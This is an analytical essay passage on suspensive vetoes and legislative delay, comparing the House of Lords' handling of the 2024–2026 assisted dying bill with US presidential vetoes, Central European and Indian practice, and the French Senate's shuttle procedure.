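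The number of government defeats is an imperfect measure of the Lords' power because it also depends on how ministers behave. In January 2022 the Lords defeated the government 14 times in one day on a policing bill, the most in a day since 1999. Russell told PoliticsHome that ministers had added a lot of new material, including new criminal offences, after the bill had passed the Commons. A more careful government might have lost fewer votes even if the Lords were just as powerful.

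Since 1997, ministers who want to introduce a bill have had to give a cabinet committee a written plan for getting it through the Lords, and the bill may go no further if they cannot convince their colleagues that it will pass. Russell found no sign of such planning in the 1970s. Ministers from that decade told interviewers that they had given the Lords little or no thought, and one remembered it as only "a nuisance". The change is good evidence that ministers now anticipate the peers' objections, though it doesn't show how many policies they change as a result.

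The same planning can make the Lords look more influential than it is. Ministers sometimes refuse MPs a concession so that they can offer it to the peers later, and the Lords then gets credit for a change the government had already decided it could accept. Tracing where amendments come from helps to some extent. A study of the 2005–06 identity cards bill that Russell cites found that more than half of the government's substantial amendments responded to concerns raised by others, and that most came from pressure in the Lords. But tracing amendments takes a lot of work for a single bill, and it misses anything ministers dropped before publication.

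The departure of most hereditary peers in 1999 is another test, because it changed who sat in the Lords but not the chamber's powers. The number of bills on which peers insisted on an amendment after the Commons had rejected it rose from four between 1974 and 1979 to 17 between 2001 and 2005, both periods of Labour government. Three quarters of peers in the 2007 survey thought the reform had made their House more legitimate, and in a 2004 survey a majority of MPs agreed. Other things had also changed, including the size of Labour's majority and the kind of laws it proposed. Government defeats in the Lords, however, fell from about 75 a year in the 1970s to 63 in the later period. Still, how peers use the delay seems likely to depend on their confidence in their right to object, as well as on the delay's length.

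The Rwanda bill of 2024, part of a plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, suggests that something besides fear of an override restrains the peers. An election was due within the year, so the government could not have used the Parliament Act before it, as Evans explained at the time. The peers could therefore have stopped the bill by holding out. They defeated the government repeatedly but gave way in April. The government lost the election in July, and its successor abandoned the plan.

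## The assisted dying bill, 2024 to 2026: a delay followed by a reversal

In June 2025 the House of Commons passed a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives with medical help. The House of Lords held it up until the session ended. When the bill came back in September 2026, the Commons voted it down. The text had hardly changed and most of the MPs were the same, so the case is a rare chance to study the effect of the delay.

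### Two votes fifteen months apart

The bill would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, which two doctors and an expert panel would have to approve. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced it in October 2024 as a private member's bill, a bill from an MP who is not a minister. The government stayed neutral and MPs could vote as they liked. They approved the bill at second reading that November by a majority of 55. On 20 June 2025 they passed it at third reading by 314 votes to 291, a majority of 23, as LabourList's *Assisted dying approved at third reading* (2025) records.

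Peers then tabled more than 1,200 amendments. They were still debating on 24 April 2026, the last day available before the session closed, and the bill lapsed without a final vote in the Lords.

Leadbeater had got her debating time by coming first in a ballot of backbench MPs. In the next session another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, came second in the ballot and reintroduced the bill on 17 June. Her text was the one MPs had already passed, with three minor changes agreed in the Lords, according to Humanists UK's *Lauren Edwards MP's Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published* (2026). Keeping this text meant that the Parliament Acts could still be used to override the Lords if they failed to pass the bill a second time. But the Commons rejected the bill at second reading on 11 September, by 286 votes to 270.

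### Who stopped voting for it

The bill lost 44 supporters between the two votes, and the number of opponents fell as well, by five.

| MPs | For and against, June 2025 | For and against, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 224–160 | 191–155 |
| Conservative | 20–92 | 17–90 |
| Liberal Democrat | 56–15 | 52–17 |
| All MPs | 314–291 | 270–286 |

The September party figures come from *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) on the Ayes and Noes website, which tracks Commons votes. Its full list has two more noes than the official result, perhaps because it includes the tellers (the MPs who count the votes). Sums based on the list may therefore be out by one or two.

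New members cannot explain much of the change. There had been no general election, and Christian Today's *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'* called it almost exactly the same Parliament. For new members alone to overturn the majority of 23, at least 12 seats would have had to pass from supporters to opponents. The best-known changes were the departure of Keir Starmer, who had supported the bill as prime minister, and the arrival of his successor, Andy Burnham, who did not vote.

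*UK End of Life Bill falls* (Nugent, 2026) attributes the defeat to about fifty Labour MPs who did not vote. The vote counts mostly support this. In June 2025, 18 Labour MPs did not vote, including tellers. In September 2026, 58 did not, including five whom Ayes and Noes lists separately as Labour and Co-operative. If Labour MPs had voted as they did in June 2025 and everyone else as they did in September 2026, the bill would have passed by about 12 votes. If Labour MPs had voted as they did in September and everyone else as they did in June, it would still have failed by about five.

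Party totals can hide MPs who changed sides, because a switch from yes to no is cancelled out when an earlier opponent stays away. Mullock (2026), in *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, counts 37 Labour MPs who voted for the bill in June 2025 but either stayed away or voted against it in September. The absences alone were enough to defeat the bill unless more than 20 of the 37 voted against it. Labour's noes fell from 160 to 155, so that many switches would have required at least 26 of the party's earlier opponents to stop voting against the bill. This is unlikely, since Mullock also says that opponents mobilised more effectively than supporters.

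So Nugent is probably right that MPs not voting mattered more than MPs switching sides. It is less clear that the cause was specific to Labour, which lost the most votes largely because it had supplied most of them. Labour support fell by 15 per cent, while support in the other parties combined fell by 12 per cent, from 90 votes to 79. The number voting against hardly changed in the other parties either.

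During the earlier fall in support, doubters had been more willing to vote against the bill. Between November 2024 and June 2025, Labour's yes votes fell by ten and its no votes rose by 13. Jeffery, in *Assisted dying*, counts 56 MPs from all parties who switched their vote in those seven months. The bill was therefore losing support before the Lords considered it.

### Why they stopped

New evidence does not appear to explain the bill's defeat, though opponents say it does. Right To Life UK, which campaigned against the bill, says in LifeNews' *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026) that scrutiny and expert testimony had shown that no such law could be safe. If new evidence had persuaded MPs, we would expect the number of noes to rise and MPs to cite things they had not known in June 2025. Instead, the noes fell, and most of the reported objections were familiar.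 The Royal College of Psychiatrists thought the bill left too many questions open about people with mental illness, but it had already announced in May 2025, a month before MPs passed the bill, that it could not support it. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, told the Commons that when he had to judge whether a patient had six months to live, he was wrong as often as he was right. That is a serious problem for a law built on a six-month prognosis, but it was equally serious when MPs passed the bill in 2025.

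Some of the evidence was newer. In the last Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Fox thanked the House for its long scrutiny because it had brought out a warning from Lord Stevens about an open-ended clause. The Scottish Parliament had also rejected a similar bill in March 2026, though French lawmakers backed one in July. This evidence may have unsettled some supporters enough to make them stay away from the vote, but it doesn't seem to have turned many of them into opponents.

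Extra time could also have changed votes without any new facts, by letting MPs reconsider a decision they were uneasy about. The clearest example is Janet Daby, a Labour MP who had backed the bill and spoke against it in September. She told the Commons that she had had nightmares about death after her earlier vote. "I had to wrestle with myself," she said, and she could not in good conscience vote for the bill again. Defenders of delay hope for this kind of reconsideration, but hers is one case, and Christian Today says only that "some" MPs who had supported the first bill declared against the second. Reflection would probably also move some MPs towards the bill. At least four of the 191 Labour MPs who voted for it in September had not done so in June 2025, although some of them may have been absent then or not yet elected.

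Any effect of the change of prime minister should appear mainly among Labour MPs, and more as absences than as votes against the bill. Burnham favoured assisted dying in principle but wanted better palliative care first, and he said he would abstain so as not to "unduly influence the debate". Mullock thinks his emphasis on care may have swayed some Labour MPs, and the pattern of Labour absences is consistent with this. But support also fell by 12 per cent in the other parties, whose members had no reason to follow him. At that rate, Labour would have lost about 27 votes instead of 33, and the bill would still have failed. The comparison is crude because the other parties lost only 11 votes between them, but it suggests that the bill would have failed without Burnham's influence.

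A fourth possibility is that MPs disliked having to vote on the same text again. In June 2025 an MP who wanted assisted dying but thought the bill badly drafted could vote for it and leave the Lords to repair it. By September the Lords had not done so, and supporters were talking of enacting the bill without the Lords' consent. ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports that Edwards asked MPs to send the bill back so that peers could "finish what they started". A yes vote therefore still allowed further changes, but it carried a greater risk that the text would become law as it stood. An MP could stop supporting the bill for that reason without having changed their opinion of it.

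If this explanation is right, people who accept the bill's principle should have complained about its details, and its half-hearted supporters should have abstained. Nugent reports that several MPs stressed that they were voting on this particular bill. They pointed out that it would come into force within four years even if palliative and social care were still inadequate. Ashley Dalton, an MP with incurable cancer, said that none of the professional bodies that would have to carry it out would vouch that it was safe or workable. According to Mullock, the bill also left ministers to decide later where assisted deaths would take place and how the service would fit into the National Health Service. MPs could have changed the text themselves, but they would have lost the override unless they used the rare procedure of suggested amendments.

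Fatigue alone would have reduced the vote on both sides. Fox and James report in *MPs to debate assisted dying again in September* that someone on the Conservative benches said "not again" when Edwards reintroduced the bill. The longest-serving woman and man in the Commons, Diane Abbott and Edward Leigh, wrote a joint article asking colleagues to leave the divisive debate behind and fix palliative care. Turnout did fall, from 605 votes to 556, but support fell by 14 per cent and opposition by less than 2 per cent. The Conservatives turned out almost as strongly as before, despite the complaint from their benches. Weariness may have kept some supporters away, but they must already have had doubts about the bill.

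The fact that the bill's text had not been improved explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It accounts for why support fell across parties without a rise in opposition, and for the kind of objection MPs raised. But it is still an inference about MPs who were absent and so gave no speeches. Some of them probably had several of these reasons.

### Whether a few peers abused the delay

Supporters of the bill were angry well before September, because they thought a handful of peers had talked it out. Dignity in Dying, the main campaign for the bill, said in *MPs backing return of assisted dying bill outnumber opponents* that a small number of peers had tabled most of the amendments to prevent a conclusive vote, after the Commons had given the bill more than 100 hours of scrutiny. Two hundred peers wrote to MPs to criticise the filibuster. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, said the Lords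 had "disgraced Parliament", and Simon Opher, a Labour MP, said an unelected chamber must not dictate to a democracy.

Mark Elliott, a constitutional lawyer, replied in *The fall of the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, published in Public Law for Everyone, that the Parliament Act already protects the elected chamber. The Salisbury convention did not apply because the government had not promised the bill in its manifesto. Lord Falconer, who led the bill in the Lords, said a question of conscience could never be in a manifesto. Elliott saw no constitutional reason to exclude one, though he accepted that parties might think including it unwise.

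Elliott also pointed out that many MPs had said they were voting for the bill on the assumption that the Lords would examine it further, so they had little reason to complain when peers examined it thoroughly. The bill had also reached Parliament without the usual preparation. Baroness Berger listed the missing steps, which included a public consultation and any comparison with other countries.

These are good answers to the claim that the Lords must pass whatever the Commons sends them, but weaker answers to the complaint about the filibuster. The Lords as a body never rejected the bill, and nobody knows whether a majority of peers would have. Two hundred signatures show that many members objected to the tactic, but they fall well short of half the House. Elliott conceded that some peers had set out to kill the bill, and that fewer, better-chosen amendments would have let the House reach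 a view on an improved version. The two Houses could then have tried to agree.

The most determined members of a reviewing body can therefore control its power to delay. The override does not prevent this, because a bill that runs out of time counts as rejected, as the hunting bill did in 2003, so a minority can impose the full delay without winning a vote or giving the House's reasons. Requiring a recorded vote for any objection would prevent this.

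The Commons also has weaker protection when the bill is a private member's bill. A minister, Alan Campbell, confirmed that the Parliament Acts cover such bills. But a government can give its own bill time in the next session, whereas this one came back because a willing MP did well in the ballot for private members' bills. If the ballot had gone differently, a few peers might have stopped the bill without MPs getting a second vote.

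### A changed decision and a better one

The delay almost certainly changed the outcome. If peers had finished their work within the first session, MPs would only have had to consider the Lords' amendments, and some form of assisted dying law would probably have been passed by now, though it would not yet be in operation. Because the bill lapsed, the whole question came back to the Commons.

The delay may not have changed anyone's mind. The majority fell by 32 in the seven months before the Lords received the bill and by another 39 in the fifteen months after that. Support might have fallen at much the same rate if the peers had said nothing. The delay would still have been decisive, because it made MPs vote again after their majority had gone. It tested whether support would last, much as Necker and Thouret wanted a long delay to do in 1789, except that no election came between the votes.

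None of this shows whether the second decision was better than the first. People who think the bill would have put the vulnerable at risk believe the delay saved lives. Dalton told MPs that after her own diagnosis she had been depressed and had wondered whether it would be fairer to everyone if she died soon, and that the feeling had passed. Supporters of the bill point to the harm the existing law does. Claire Hazelgrove described how her mother, who had good palliative care but was still in severe pain at times, ended her life alone because her family could not lawfully help or even know. The majority of 16 in the second vote is weak evidence that Parliament had learned which danger is greater.

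The delay also had an effect that no later vote could undo. When the Commons passed the bill in 2025, CARE's *Assisted Suicide Bill passes by 314-291* (2025) gave 2029 as the expected start date for the service. By September 2026 the earliest date was 2031. Even if MPs had confirmed their decision, people who became terminally ill between those dates would have lost an option that the Commons had twice voted to give them. Opponents can reply that a wrongful death under a bad law would be just as irreversible.

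The process is easier to judge than the result. MPs had more testimony in September than in June 2025, and at least one had thought hard about her vote. But after 14 days of debate in the Lords, the bill came back with only three minor changes. MPs who liked the principle but distrusted the drafting might have supported a version that dealt with the main objections, but neither House got to vote on one. The filibuster kept the Lords from producing such a version, and the identical-text rule then discouraged the Commons from doing so.

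Mullock thinks any future bill should settle the practical questions before Parliament votes. According to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*, an MP could introduce a new bill next year, but it would have to start from scratch. Edwards warned before the vote that a defeat might keep the subject out of Parliament for another decade.

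## Presidential vetoes that a legislature can override

When an American president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each house of Congress pass it again. A smaller majority cannot enact the bill just by waiting, as a majority in the House of Commons can.

### Ten days and a second vote

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. A president who objects returns it with written reasons to the house where it began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, that house records the reasons in its journal and must "proceed to reconsider" the bill, but it does not have to hold a vote. It can send the bill to a committee and leave it there until it dies at the end of the two-year Congress. If members do vote, they decide whether to pass the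 same bill despite the objections. The other house votes only if the first reaches two thirds.

The threshold is based only on members who vote. An override takes 290 votes if all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote, but only 267 if 35 opponents stay away.

The American procedure requires no minimum delay, so a large enough majority can override a veto almost at once, whereas no majority could shorten the delay imposed by the French veto of 1791. On 11 August 1856 President Franklin Pierce vetoed a bill to improve navigation on the Mississippi at the Des Moines Rapids. The House overrode him the same day by 130 votes to 54, and the Senate followed five days later.

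### Hamilton's case for the veto

Alexander Hamilton defended this arrangement in *Federalist 73* (March 1788; reprinted by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024). He argued that the veto would let presidents protect their own powers from the legislature, as Mounier wanted for the French king a year later, and would guard the public against bad laws passed in haste, by mistake or on purpose.

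Critics objected that one person was unlikely to be wiser than a whole legislature. Hamilton replied that the veto was justified because the legislature could err, even if the president was no wiser. He argued that when people in different situations examine a measure, they are less likely to miss the same mistake or share the same passion. He thought bad motives were much less likely to "infect all the parts of the government" at the same moment and on the same subject than to affect each part in turn.

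This is a better answer to Sieyès than the French supporters of the veto gave, because a reviewing body that errs more often can still catch some of the deciding body's errors. But it assumes that the two bodies err for different reasons.

Hamilton then answered the objection that "the power of preventing bad laws includes that of preventing good ones". He thought this would worry few people who understood the harm done by constantly changing laws, which he considered the worst fault of American government at the time. He argued that anything that slowed lawmaking and kept things as they were was more likely to do good than harm, and that stopping a number of bad laws would make up for losing a few good ones.

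Whether it is worth losing some good laws to stop bad ones depends on how many of the laws are bad. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws, 20 of them bad, and the president vetoes half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. If every veto holds, this stops ten bad laws and eight good ones. If only four of the 100 are bad, the same president stops two bad laws and nine or ten good ones. The vetoes could still be worthwhile if bad laws do much more harm than good laws do good, but Hamilton's reply is much weaker for a legislature that rarely passes bad laws. The reply is also less necessary when a veto can only delay a law, since the good laws still take effect eventually.

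Hamilton preferred an overridable veto to an absolute one, partly because presidents would be more willing to use it. A president might be afraid to kill a bill alone but willing to return it to Congress with arguments, knowing that the veto would stand only if more than a third of one house agreed. Necker later gave the French king similar advice. Hamilton also expected the veto to work without anyone using it, because legislators who foresaw an objection would hold back.

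### How often Congress overrides

U.S. presidents issued 2,599 vetoes between 1789 and 31 August 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* counts 2,597 before the two that Trump issued in December 2025, and the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists none between 3 January and 31 August 2026.

| Type of veto, 1789 to August 2026 | Vetoes | Overrides |
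|---|---|---|
| Regular (the president returns the bill) | 1,533 | 112 |
| Pocket (the bill dies unsigned after Congress adjourns) | 1,066 | Not possible |
| Total | 2,599 | 112 |

Congress has overridden about 7 per cent of regular vetoes, the kind it can override. Grover Cleveland and Franklin Roosevelt together issued 718 of these, and Congress overrode 16. For all other presidents, the rate is about 12 per cent. Many of Cleveland's vetoes were of bills granting pensions to individual Civil War veterans. Congress has overridden vetoes of appropriations bills at a higher rate than vetoes overall. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2019) found that it had overridden 12 of 83 such vetoes, or 14.5 per cent.

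Congress overrode 15 of the 21 regular vetoes issued by Andrew Johnson, who became president in 1865. His opponents held more than two thirds of the seats in both houses for most of his term, because the defeated southern states had not yet regained their seats. Few other presidents have faced opposing majorities that large.

The votes on failed overrides show whether a president's objection changed members' minds or only had the support of a third of them. From 1792 to 1862, 28 attempts to override failed. In 11 of them, the bill did not win even a simple majority in a house that had earlier passed it, so a veto that a simple majority could override would have stopped these bills too. The clearest case is a bill to appoint more army medical officers, which Abraham Lincoln vetoed in July 1862. The Senate reconsidered it the same day and voted against it by 37 to 0.

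In the other 17 votes, the majority still wanted the bill. In 1859 the House voted by 105 to 96 to override James Buchanan's veto of a bill giving public land to agricultural colleges, and in 1860 the Senate voted by 28 to 18 to override his veto of free farms for settlers. Both votes fell short of two-thirds, but both policies became law in 1862, after Lincoln had replaced Buchanan and most southern members had left Congress. The two-thirds rule had let Buchanan delay the policies by two to three years. No rule limited the delay, and it might have lasted much longer if the next president had agreed with him.

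### A third plus one

If everyone votes, a president needs the support of 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators to sustain a veto. Thirty-four senators are enough even if almost the whole House votes to override. A party with more than a third of the seats in either house can protect every veto of a president it supports.

Even a landslide rarely gives a party the two-thirds majorities in both houses needed to override a veto. In the elections of November 2026, the Democrats won 56 per cent of the national vote for the House and at least 260 seats. They and their independent allies will have 56 senators. To override a veto by Trump, they will need the votes of about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

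Trump's two vetoes of December 2025 tested whether members of Congress who had supported a bill would also vote to override its veto. One bill would have eased the repayment terms for a water pipeline in south-eastern Colorado, and the other concerned land used by the Miccosukee, a Native American tribe in Florida. Both had passed Congress unanimously, according to NOTUS's *Dozens Of House Republicans Break With Trump*. When the House voted on the vetoes in January 2026, 35 Republicans voted to override on the pipeline bill and about two dozen on the Miccosukee bill. The House had fewer than 215 Democrats, so the pipeline override could have received at most about 250 votes, well short of two thirds.

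Trump's veto message called the pipeline project "economically unviable" and objected to letting local users repay over 75 years at half the interest (Crerar, 2025, *Trump issues first veto of second term, blocks Colorado water pipeline*). Cost was a real issue, with $249 million already spent and a projected total of $1.3 billion. But Trump had also promised to retaliate against Colorado for imprisoning Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted over tampering with election equipment. In *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term*, Price and Kinnard (2025) observed that both vetoes had the effect of punishing people who had opposed him on other matters.

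Some Republicans may have found the message about costs convincing. They had let the bill through without a recorded vote, so perhaps few had looked at it closely. A simpler explanation, given in an Associated Press report in Newsday, was that Republicans did not want to fight their president in an election year over bills of little national importance. This would also explain why they sustained both vetoes even though the bills had so little in common. Reconsideration changed the result, as it should, but probably more because members had learned what the president wanted than because they had learned about water.

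A veto can let a president continue something Congress wants to stop, although Hamilton assumed that a veto keeps things as they are. In 2019 both houses voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the Senate failed to override him. During the war with Iran in 2026, PolitiFact explained that if Trump vetoed a resolution to end the fighting, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, far more than had supported the idea.

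In June 2026 both houses instead passed a concurrent resolution against the war, which does not go to the president. A 1973 law had provided for such resolutions as a way to end military operations. But according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure has legal effect only if it goes to the president for signature or veto, and the White House said that the resolution had no force. The French Assembly had also looked for a way around a veto during a war, but it had no comparable statute to rely on.

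### Lower thresholds in Central and Eastern Europe

Poland's president has 21 days to sign a bill, refer it to the Constitutional Tribunal or return it with reasons to the Sejm, the lower house. The Sejm can override a veto with three fifths of the votes, provided at least half of its 460 members are present. If all members vote, an override takes 276 votes, so 185 deputies can sustain the veto. Until the constitution of 1997, the threshold was two thirds, or 307 votes if all members voted.

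The 31-vote difference between three fifths and two thirds mattered in December 2008. The governing parties, led by Donald Tusk, had won 240 seats the year before, and the main left-wing alliance had won 53. Together they could reach only the lower threshold. Left-wing deputies helped the government override President Lech Kaczyński's veto of a law that restricted early retirement, but not his vetoes of hospital reforms. Because three fifths was enough, a small opposition party could decide which of these vetoes stood.

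No such party was available after the 2023 election. Tusk's new coalition won 248 seats, while Law and Justice, the largest opposition party, won 194, enough to sustain a veto by itself. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, became president in August 2025. Within three weeks he vetoed a bill that would have made it easier to build wind turbines on land and another that extended support for Ukrainian refugees. In December the Sejm tried and failed to override his veto of a bill regulating cryptocurrency firms. A three-fifths requirement blocks a government in this position as effectively as a two-thirds requirement would.

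A veto can still lead to a compromise if the president prefers a different law to no law. Nawrocki objected that the refugee bill paid child benefit to Ukrainians who did not work. In September parliament passed a new version that required most recipients to work, and he signed it. The government got most of its policy without an override, but had to accept the president's condition on child benefit.

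The Czech president is weaker, because 101 of the 200 deputies can override a veto. In December 2005 the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill that let same-sex couples register their partnerships, with 86 votes in favour and many members absent. President Václav Klaus vetoed it the following February. In March the deputies passed it again with 101 votes, exactly the number required. The veto delayed the law by about a month and required supporters to find 15 more votes than the bill had received in December.

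Estonia's parliament needs only a simple majority to pass a law again after the president returns it. In 2025 it voted to make the country's churches cut ties with foreign religious bodies that threatened national security. The law was aimed mainly at the influence of the Moscow Patriarchate. President Alar Karis refused to sign it because he thought it restricted religious freedom too much. Parliament amended the law in response in June, but he refused again. In September it passed the amended text a second time, which meant he had to either sign it or go to the Supreme Court. He asked the court to decide whether the law was constitutional.

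Lithuania's parliament can accept a president's objections more easily than it can reject them. The president can return a law with proposed amendments, which parliament can adopt by an ordinary vote. To pass its original text instead, parliament needs the votes of more than half of all its members, or 71 of 141. If 100 members vote, 51 can pass the president's version, but the original still needs 71. British MPs can suggest changes to the Lords without losing their power to override, whereas in Lithuania the president, who objects to the law, proposes the changes.

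As with the Lords, counting overrides leaves out much of what these presidents achieve. A parliament can also amend the vetoed bill or drop it, and the changes may be anything from a corrected date to the president's main demand. In *Presidential Activism and Veto Power in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017), Philipp Köker studied vetoes in nine countries of the region between 1990 and 2010 and found that popularly elected presidents used their powers more actively than those chosen by parliament. This resembles the change in the House of Lords after 1999, when peers who felt more legitimate insisted on their amendments more often.

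### Silence and the pocket veto

A president may also do nothing. If Congress is in session when the ten days run out, the bill becomes law without a signature. A large housing bill became law this way in July 2026. Trump had withdrawn from a planned signing in June and was demanding that Congress first pass the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote, but Congress did not pass it. According to Fortune (2026), the previous bill to become law without a signature was an extension of sanctions on Iran in 2016.

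If Congress has adjourned and so prevented the bill's return, the bill fails unless the president signs it, which is called a pocket veto. The House Clerk's guide, *Presidential Vetoes (1789 to Present)*, calls it an absolute veto because Congress has no chance to override it. Congress can pass a new bill when it meets again, but the president can veto that one too. In 1864 Lincoln used a pocket veto to stop the Wade–Davis Bill, which set harsh conditions for readmitting the southern states, without needing the support of a third of either house.

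Pocket vetoes account for 41 per cent of all vetoes, but Congress has learned to prevent them by letting its officers receive veto messages while members are away. It also avoids formally adjourning by holding pro forma sessions, brief meetings at which it usually does no business. JURIST's *Trump conditions housing bill signing on contested proof-of-citizenship voting law* explained in advance that, because of such sessions, a housing bill would become law during the summer recess if Trump took no action. Vetoing it openly would have risked an override, since the bill had passed both houses by more than two thirds.

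Presidents have sometimes returned a bill during a short congressional break while maintaining that they had already killed it by pocket veto. Brookings (2024) calls these "protective return" vetoes and counts them as regular vetoes, as Congress does. The official records agree on the numbers only because someone decided how to classify these disputed cases. In 2000, Bill Clinton issued the last pocket veto that Congress accepted as valid.

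The president has ten days to act on a bill, whether or not Congress is sitting. If the president does not respond in that time, the bill's fate depends on what the rules prescribe for silence. A deadline protects the deciding body only if silence lets the decision go ahead or at least gives that body another vote.

### Indian governors who did not decide

India's constitution gives state governors a suspensive veto over most bills. A governor can return a bill with comments, but if the state legislature passes it again by an ordinary majority, with or without changes, the governor "shall not withhold assent". This is formally among the weakest vetoes in this section, but the constitution sets no deadline for signing a bill and says only that a governor should return one "as soon as possible". A governor can also reserve a bill for India's president, who has no deadline either.

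India's national government chooses the state governors, who often serve in states that its opponents control. One such state is Tamil Nadu, in the south, where the legislature sent the governor 12 bills between January 2020 and April 2023, most of them about who appoints the heads of public universities. R. N. Ravi, governor since 2021, left them undecided. The state took the matter to the Supreme Court in autumn 2023, and within weeks Ravi withheld assent from ten of the bills and reserved the other two for the president to decide on. The legislature passed the ten again, unchanged, on 18 November. Ravi reserved these for the president too, instead of signing them.

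The legislature had now met the only condition for an override, but the bills still had not become law. The governor had withheld assent without returning the bills with comments, so the legislature had no objections it could answer by amending them. In Britain, the peers who talked out the assisted dying bill at least left a record of their arguments, and they could keep talking only until the session ended.

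On 8 April 2025 two judges of the Supreme Court ruled that Ravi had acted unlawfully. They treated the ten bills as having received his assent on the day the legislature sent them back, and the state published them as laws within days. The judges also set time limits for all governors and the president. A governor would have one month to withhold assent or reserve a bill on the advice of the state's ministers, three months to do so against their advice, and one month to sign a bill that the legislature had passed again. The president would have three months to decide on a reserved bill. If a governor or the president missed a limit, the state could go to court.

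The national government objected that judges were writing deadlines into a constitution that contained none. In May President Droupadi Murmu asked the Supreme Court for an advisory opinion on 14 questions. On 20 November 2025, five judges advised that courts could not impose fixed time limits on governors or the president, or treat a bill as having received assent when nobody had given it. In their view, this would let the court take over a power that belonged to someone else.

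The same judges said that a governor could not simply keep a bill. A governor who withheld assent had to return the bill to the legislature with comments, unless it was a money bill. If a governor delayed for a long time without explanation, a court could order a decision within a reasonable period, but could not say what the decision should be. A state therefore has a remedy, but it must sue each time, and nobody can know in advance how long a delay a court will find unreasonable.

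There is a good argument for flexibility, since a governor may need a week for a short bill and several months for one that conflicts with national law, and a fixed limit could encourage a hasty refusal. The Indian judges also had to interpret a constitution that gave no number of days. The designers of a new veto could avoid the problem by setting a limit and allowing one extension of known length.

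The Tamil Nadu bills waited between seven months and almost four years before the governor announced any decision. He could not lawfully have refused them permanently, but keeping them had the same effect for as long as it lasted. A bill that India's national parliament passed in 1986 to widen the government's power to intercept mail never became law. President Zail Singh neither signed nor returned it before he left office the next year. His successor returned it in 1990, when another government was in power, and the government of the day withdrew it in 2002. Parliament could have overridden the president by an ordinary majority once he returned the bill, but not during the more than three years before that.

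## The French Senate: how delay turns into bargaining power

The French Senate can delay, but usually can't stop, a law that both the government and the National Assembly, the directly elected lower house, want to pass. It often gets something in return for letting a bill through sooner. The political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money used France to study how much a house can gain by delaying bills, even when everyone knows it would lose in the end.

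### The shuttle and the last word

A French bill goes back and forth between the two houses until both pass the same text. The French call this the navette, or shuttle. If the houses still disagree after two readings each, the prime minister can convene a joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators to write a compromise. Under the accelerated procedure, the prime minister can do this after only one reading each.

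If the joint committee agrees on a text, the government decides whether to put it to the two houses. If the committee fails, or either house rejects its text, each house reads the bill once more. The government can then ask the Assembly to decide alone, by a simple majority. The Assembly can take the committee's text, if there is one, or the last text it passed, and it may add amendments that the Senate adopted. This lets deputies accept a senator's improvement at the final stage without losing their override, which British MPs risk when they amend a bill.

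The Senate's power is suspensive only if the government asks the National Assembly to make the final decision. Otherwise the bill can shuttle between the two chambers indefinitely, and the Senate can block it for good. The Senate also has an absolute veto over laws that supplement the constitution (organic laws) if they concern the Senate itself, and over constitutional amendments unless the president puts them to a referendum.

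According to the Sénat's *Comparaisons statistiques pluriannuelles*, Parliament passed 3,966 laws other than treaties between 1959 and September 2025. The houses agreed on 2,452 during the shuttle and another 1,020 through a joint committee. The Assembly had the last word on the remaining 494, or one in eight.

### The assisted dying law of 2026

France's assisted dying bill went through every stage, including two full readings in each house. *Droit à l'aide à mourir* (Sénat, 2026) gives the first three Assembly votes, and *France's National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill* (Corbet and Petrequin, 2026) reports the last.

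| Stage | National Assembly | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 305–199 | Rejected |
| Second reading | 299–226 | Rejected |
| New reading, after the joint committee failed | 295–232 | Voted not to debate it |
| Last word, 15 July 2026 | 291–241 | No vote |

The Senate delayed the assisted dying bill for about a year, but the Assembly changed little in it. The Senate's social affairs committee had wanted to limit assisted dying to patients expected to die soon, and the deputies refused. They did tighten some rules, such as those on where a patient may take the lethal substance, and dropped two new criminal offences that the committee had opposed. The committee believes its work inspired most of the procedural changes, which is plausible, though deputies may have wanted some of them anyway.

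The Senate did so badly partly because it had no agreed text to offer. Some senators opposed any form of assisted dying, others wanted a law as broad as the Assembly's, and a third group backed the committee's narrower version, which twice failed to win a majority. According to the Senate's report of the joint committee's meeting on 2 June, one member said that at least one house would reject any text the joint committee produced.

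The majority in the Assembly shrank from 106 to 50. Unlike in Britain, this was mainly because opponents gained 42 votes, while supporters lost only 14. A united Senate might have used the deputies' fear of losing their majority. The Senate also had another way to challenge the law that did not depend on delay. Its president was among those who referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which upheld it on 14 August with three reservations about how to interpret it, as AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026) records.

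A bill against social and tax fraud followed a more typical course that year, because the joint committee reached agreement. According to the Senate's record of the debate, Olivier Henno, who reported on the committee's work for the Senate, told senators that the final text was very different from the original. Both houses had worked on the bill, so the difference does not show how much influence the Senate had.

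### What a wait is worth

Deputies who can have most of what they want now or all of it next year will settle for less now if waiting would hurt them enough. Senators can therefore ask for concessions up to about the point where deputies would rather wait. They do not need to win a vote in the Assembly or persuade anyone that they are right.

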